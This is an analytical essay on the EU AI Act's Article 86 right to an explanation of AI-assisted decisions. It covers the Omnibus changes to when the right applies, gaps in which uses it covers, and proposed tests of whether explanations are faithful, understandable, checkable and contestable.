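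The EU AI Act's right to an explanation applies only where no other EU law provides the same right. Its practical effect is therefore likely to be limited, according to an article published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The overlap with other EU laws is smallest when an official takes the AI's advice, the situation most experiments on explanations have studied.

A deployer could probably comply without using any explanation method. For example, the statement "A model selected your file, an official checked the dates of your reports, and she decided to investigate" describes the AI's role and answers the claimant's question about who decided. The Act does not define the "main elements" of a decision. The consumer organisation BEUC insists in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision-making* (2026) that the information must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.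 The recital supports this by describing the explanation as a basis for exercising one's rights.

### When Article 86 applies

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, changed the Act's timetable in July 2026. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14 (Council of the EU, 2026). These sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

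Article 86 belongs to Chapter IX, so it applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirm that the Omnibus did not change this date.

The Article 86 right to an explanation already exists on paper, but because of Article 111 it may not bind anybody yet. If a high-risk system entered service before the high-risk rules apply, "this Regulation" binds its operators, including deployers, only if the design changes significantly from then on. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks every change, shows that the old Article 111 exempted systems that entered service before 2 August 2026, the day Article 86 was due to start. The Omnibus replaced that date with the later start of Chapter III, which is December 2027 for listed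 systems, but did not move Article 86. Every system in use today entered service before then, so on a literal reading no deployer of a listed system has to answer a request for an explanation yet.

A court might reject this reading because it makes the August date pointless for Article 86. But the right concerns "high-risk" systems, and the Article 6 rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027 either. One could reply that Annex III already lists the uses and that Article 86 refers to that list. The amended Act does not settle the matter.

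Even if deployers are already bound, people may not know that they can ask for an explanation. The Omnibus postponed deployers' duty under Article 26 to tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them. It also postponed providers' duty to give deployers the information they would need to answer well.

The exemption for older systems could last much longer than the delay. It covers every unit of a model whose first unit was lawfully on the market before the deadline, as long as the design stays the same. A bank could buy a credit model in 2029 and never have to explain its decisions under Article 86, if the provider first sold that model in 2027. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calling the provision "a loophole". Systems intended for public authorities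 must comply by 2 August 2030, so the benefits office would eventually have to give explanations. The GDPR applies to both in the meantime.

### A court tool, a diagnostic device and a disinformation detector

Because Article 86 covers only Annex III, and leaves out the critical infrastructure on that list, people in similar positions have different rights.

| Use of AI | In Annex III? | Right under Article 86, once it binds the deployer |
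| --- | --- | --- |
| A risk score that helps a judge decide on bail | yes, under law enforcement or justice | yes, unless another law makes an exception |
| Software that marks cancers on scans | no, it is high-risk as a medical device under Annex I | no |
| Software that ranks patients in an emergency department | yes | yes |
| A detector of false posts | no | no |
| A model that helps decide whether to stop a benefit | yes | yes |

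The right to an explanation matters most for the court tool, since the GDPR doesn't apply to criminal proceedings and a judge makes the final decision. Some tools may be exempt under Article 6(3), which covers systems that do not materially influence decisions, such as those that only prepare a file. Kowalski notes that providers assess for themselves whether their systems qualify. Wendehorst and Dorffner think that a provider's valid exemption removes the right. But a deployer can't avoid the duty to explain by claiming that it used a high-risk system only in a minor way.

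The patient whose scan the software misreads has no claim under Article 86, although her radiologist will benefit from Articles 13 and 14. The Omnibus allows the Commission to limit those two articles for some products, including medical devices, where the law on those products already gives equivalent protection. The patient may lose less than the table suggests, because a description of the software would not tell her the risk of each option. Her lack of a claim is harder to defend when a misreading has already harmed her and she wants to know what part the software played.

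For disinformation, the closest entry in Annex III covers systems intended to influence elections or how people vote. Removing false posts during a campaign could change votes, but that is not a detector's purpose. According to Kowalski, the Commission's draft guidelines make intended purpose the only factor in deciding whether Annex III covers a system. A user whose post is removed must therefore rely on the Digital Services Act's statement of reasons.

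The claimant's case is borderline. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, but her office's score only selects people for investigation. If the office suspends payments during the investigation, she has a much stronger argument that the score led to the kind of decision both laws cover.

### Guidance, standards and research

Voluntary documents set out more requirements than the law does. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles for explainable AI. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, and these explanations should be understandable to the intended users and correctly reflect how the system produced the output. The fourth principle, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it has enough confidence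 in its output. NIST treats faithfulness and understanding as separate requirements, while the GDPR's phrase "meaningful information" does not distinguish them.

The guidance that Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020 starts from what people affected by a decision might ask. It describes six types of explanation:

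- rationale, the reasons for the decision in plain language;
- responsibility, who built and runs the system and whom to ask for a review;
- data, what information the organisation used and how;
- fairness, what it did to avoid biased or unequal treatment;
- safety and performance, what it did to make the system accurate and reliable;
- impact, how it considered the effects on individuals and society.

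Only the rationale normally requires a method such as LIME or a counterfactual search. The rest comes from records, tests and the organisation's own account of itself. Most of the questions that job-seekers and care workers asked Schmude and colleagues were not about the calculation, so this list fits them better than NIST's does. But an organisation can describe the steps it took to be fair without showing that they worked.

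The international standard ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) describes ways to meet different groups' aims for explanations at each stage of an AI system's life. It helps developers choose a method but does not set a threshold that an explanation must meet. The European standards meant to support the AI Act are late, which was one reason for the Omnibus.

In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz and colleagues derived requirements for explanations from the GDPR, the duties of company directors, and the law on product safety and liability. They found that each area of law needs explanations with different properties, and that existing explanation methods fell short mainly on correctness and on showing how confident one can be in the explanation. Chen and Storchan similarly conclude from their seven challenges that the right explanation depends heavily on who needs it and for what. The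 expert verification that Afroogh and colleagues prefer could satisfy a hospital regulator, but it would not tell CK which of her data the agency used.

The proposals overlap enough to sort them into six requirements.

| An explanation should be | Who asks for this | How to test it | What can meet it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | the Court of Justice, NIST | change the input and compare the output with what the explanation implies | readable models, counterfactuals |
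| Understandable | the GDPR, Article 86, NIST | ask readers to predict the output for a changed case | short rules, a few counterfactuals |
| Checkable | the Vienna court's expert, fact-checkers | mix right and wrong outputs and see which ones readers accept | evidence trails, access for testers |
| Honest about uncertainty | NIST, Article 13 | compare stated error rates with outcomes | tests on real cases, comparisons of equally good models |
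| Justified | the ICO and the Turing Institute, Binns | compare the stated reasons with the evidence and with practice | reasons from the people responsible |
| Contestable | Article 22, the Digital Services Act | re-examine a random sample of decisions and count the corrected mistakes | access to the file, reruns, a fair appeal |

### Short explanations that are also true

An authority could test the faithfulness of the benefits office's letters by drawing a random sample, changing each file in the way the letter describes, and running the model again. If a share $q$ of all letters is false, a sample of $n$ letters contains no false ones with a probability of $(1-q)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives approximately

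$$q \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a sample of 300 letters contains no false ones, it therefore shows with 95% confidence that no more than about 1% of all the letters are false. If recent immigrants receive a tenth of the letters, the sample contains only about 30 of theirs, and their error rate could be as high as 10%. To give them the same assurance, the authority would have to sample about 300 of their letters.

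Letters that quote a counterfactual should pass the test, since the office can compute each counterfactual exactly. A simple formula fitted to the whole model would often fail, and a language model's written rationale might too. The test would not catch an office that tells the truth selectively. To catch that, the authority has to choose some of the questions itself, for example by asking whether a different nationality would have changed the result.

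The office needs to test understanding separately, on people similar to those who receive the letters. Asking them if they understood isn't enough. The office could show them a letter and ask what would have happened if the address had been stable. A letter that lists Shapley values could be faithful to the model and still fail this test, because many readers would answer by subtracting the points for address changes.

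Simplicity and faithfulness conflict less when an explanation does not try to cover everything. Suppose the office adopts a model with 12 yes-or-no inputs. Each person's file then has 4,095 possible alternatives. A letter could report the effect of changing each input alone in 12 statements, but covering every pair would take 66 more. The office has to leave out or summarise most of the alternatives, and a summary such as "we look for unstable households" is easy to read but false for many files. A few exact statements are safer, as long as the office makes clear that they are a selection and tells the reader how to ask about others.

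### Checking an explanation without exposing secrets

An explanation that makes a decision checkable should help readers accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones. A simple measure of this is the share of correct outputs they accept minus the share of wrong outputs they accept. Without explanations, the caseworker who reviewed 20 files accepted 11 of 14 correct outputs and 1 of 6 wrong ones, a score of about 0.62. With explanations, the caseworker accepted 13 of 14 correct outputs and 4 of 6 wrong ones, and the score fell to about 0.26. A test that used only correct outputs would have shown an improvement.

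Sources and evidence trails do best on this requirement, but the test has to include wrong outputs that cite persuasive sources, like those that misled Chanda's physicians.

Checking whether the organisation described its model truthfully is a separate task, and it can conflict with privacy. The Vienna expert's list would have let CK compare her score with other people's. But the list would be of little use without dates of birth, sexes and addresses, which together are often enough to identify a neighbour. The list also includes the formula, which the agency may regard as a trade secret.

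The Court's solution, to let an authority or a court see the material, can resolve much of this conflict if someone then tests the scores. The authority could compare a few thousand of them in confidence and tell CK whether people with the same data received the same score. She would have to trust the result, but the authority has no stake in her refusal. The ruling does not require such a test. An authority that only reads the documents will learn only what the agency claims about its model, so it will need staff who can do more than read them.

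### Saying how often the system is wrong

Under both the GDPR and Article 86, the person can receive a full explanation that omits the error rate. Article 13 will require providers to disclose accuracy to deployers, but deployers need not pass the figure on. The omission is strange, because an error rate is useful even to someone who doesn't understand the model.

A stated error rate is also among the easier claims to test. If the office tells 200 people that 60% of those with their score have committed fraud, investigations should confirm about 120 cases. Chance alone would rarely take the number below 106 or above 134. But the office can check only the people it investigates, and a court can't observe what the defendants it jails would have done if released, so they must report error rates with a warning about the missing outcomes. For a disputed label such as "misleading", a platform can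 report at most how many labellers would disagree.

LIME and SHAP don't supply these figures. The office would need outcome data and, to show how arbitrary a flag might be, results from other equally accurate models. Reporting all of this can make a letter harder to understand. The fact-checker who asked what distinguishes 65% from 74% would probably find a count clearer, such as "40 of every 100 people we flag turn out to have done nothing wrong". The office may dislike this sentence because it invites people to object.

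### Reasons and remedies

No explanation method can justify a decision, but an authority can test some of what an organisation offers as justification. It can ask why the developer chose the outcome the model predicts, compare the answer with other evidence, and check whether the organisation follows its stated reasons. This would have exposed the problem with the health-cost algorithm, because its users said they were looking for patients with complex needs but the model predicted spending.

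The authority can also test thresholds for consistency, since each one implies a ratio between the harms of the two kinds of mistake. If the office publishes that ratio, people can argue about it and the authority can check whether the office applies it. But an office may want to keep its exact threshold secret so that fraudsters can't stay just below it. In that case, the office could publish the ratio for an outside committee to approve but withhold the scores, although this makes public scrutiny less direct.

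Contestability is the easiest requirement to fake with a favourable statistic. Suppose an office wrongly flags 100 people. Sixty realise from the letter they receive that something is wrong, 20 of them object, and 15 win. The office can truthfully report that three-quarters of objections succeed, although it has corrected only 15% of its mistakes. A better test is to re-examine a random sample of all flags in depth, including those nobody objected to, and count how many of the mistakes the ordinary procedure had already corrected. The office should compare the results for different groups, because some are less likely to object than others.

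A reviewer who sees the model's score first may simply repeat it. The GDPR's right to human intervention would be more useful if the reviewer read the file and the claimant's letter before seeing the score, since deciding before seeing a model's output has slightly reduced overreliance in experiments. This takes longer and requires an official with the authority to overrule the model.

Article 86 has no procedure for challenging a decision. Wendehorst and Dorffner treat such a challenge as separate from the right to an explanation. A challenge to a refused loan, for example, depends on consumer credit, anti-discrimination and data protection law. A claimant who receives a perfect explanation would still have to find another rule that obliges the office to reconsider.
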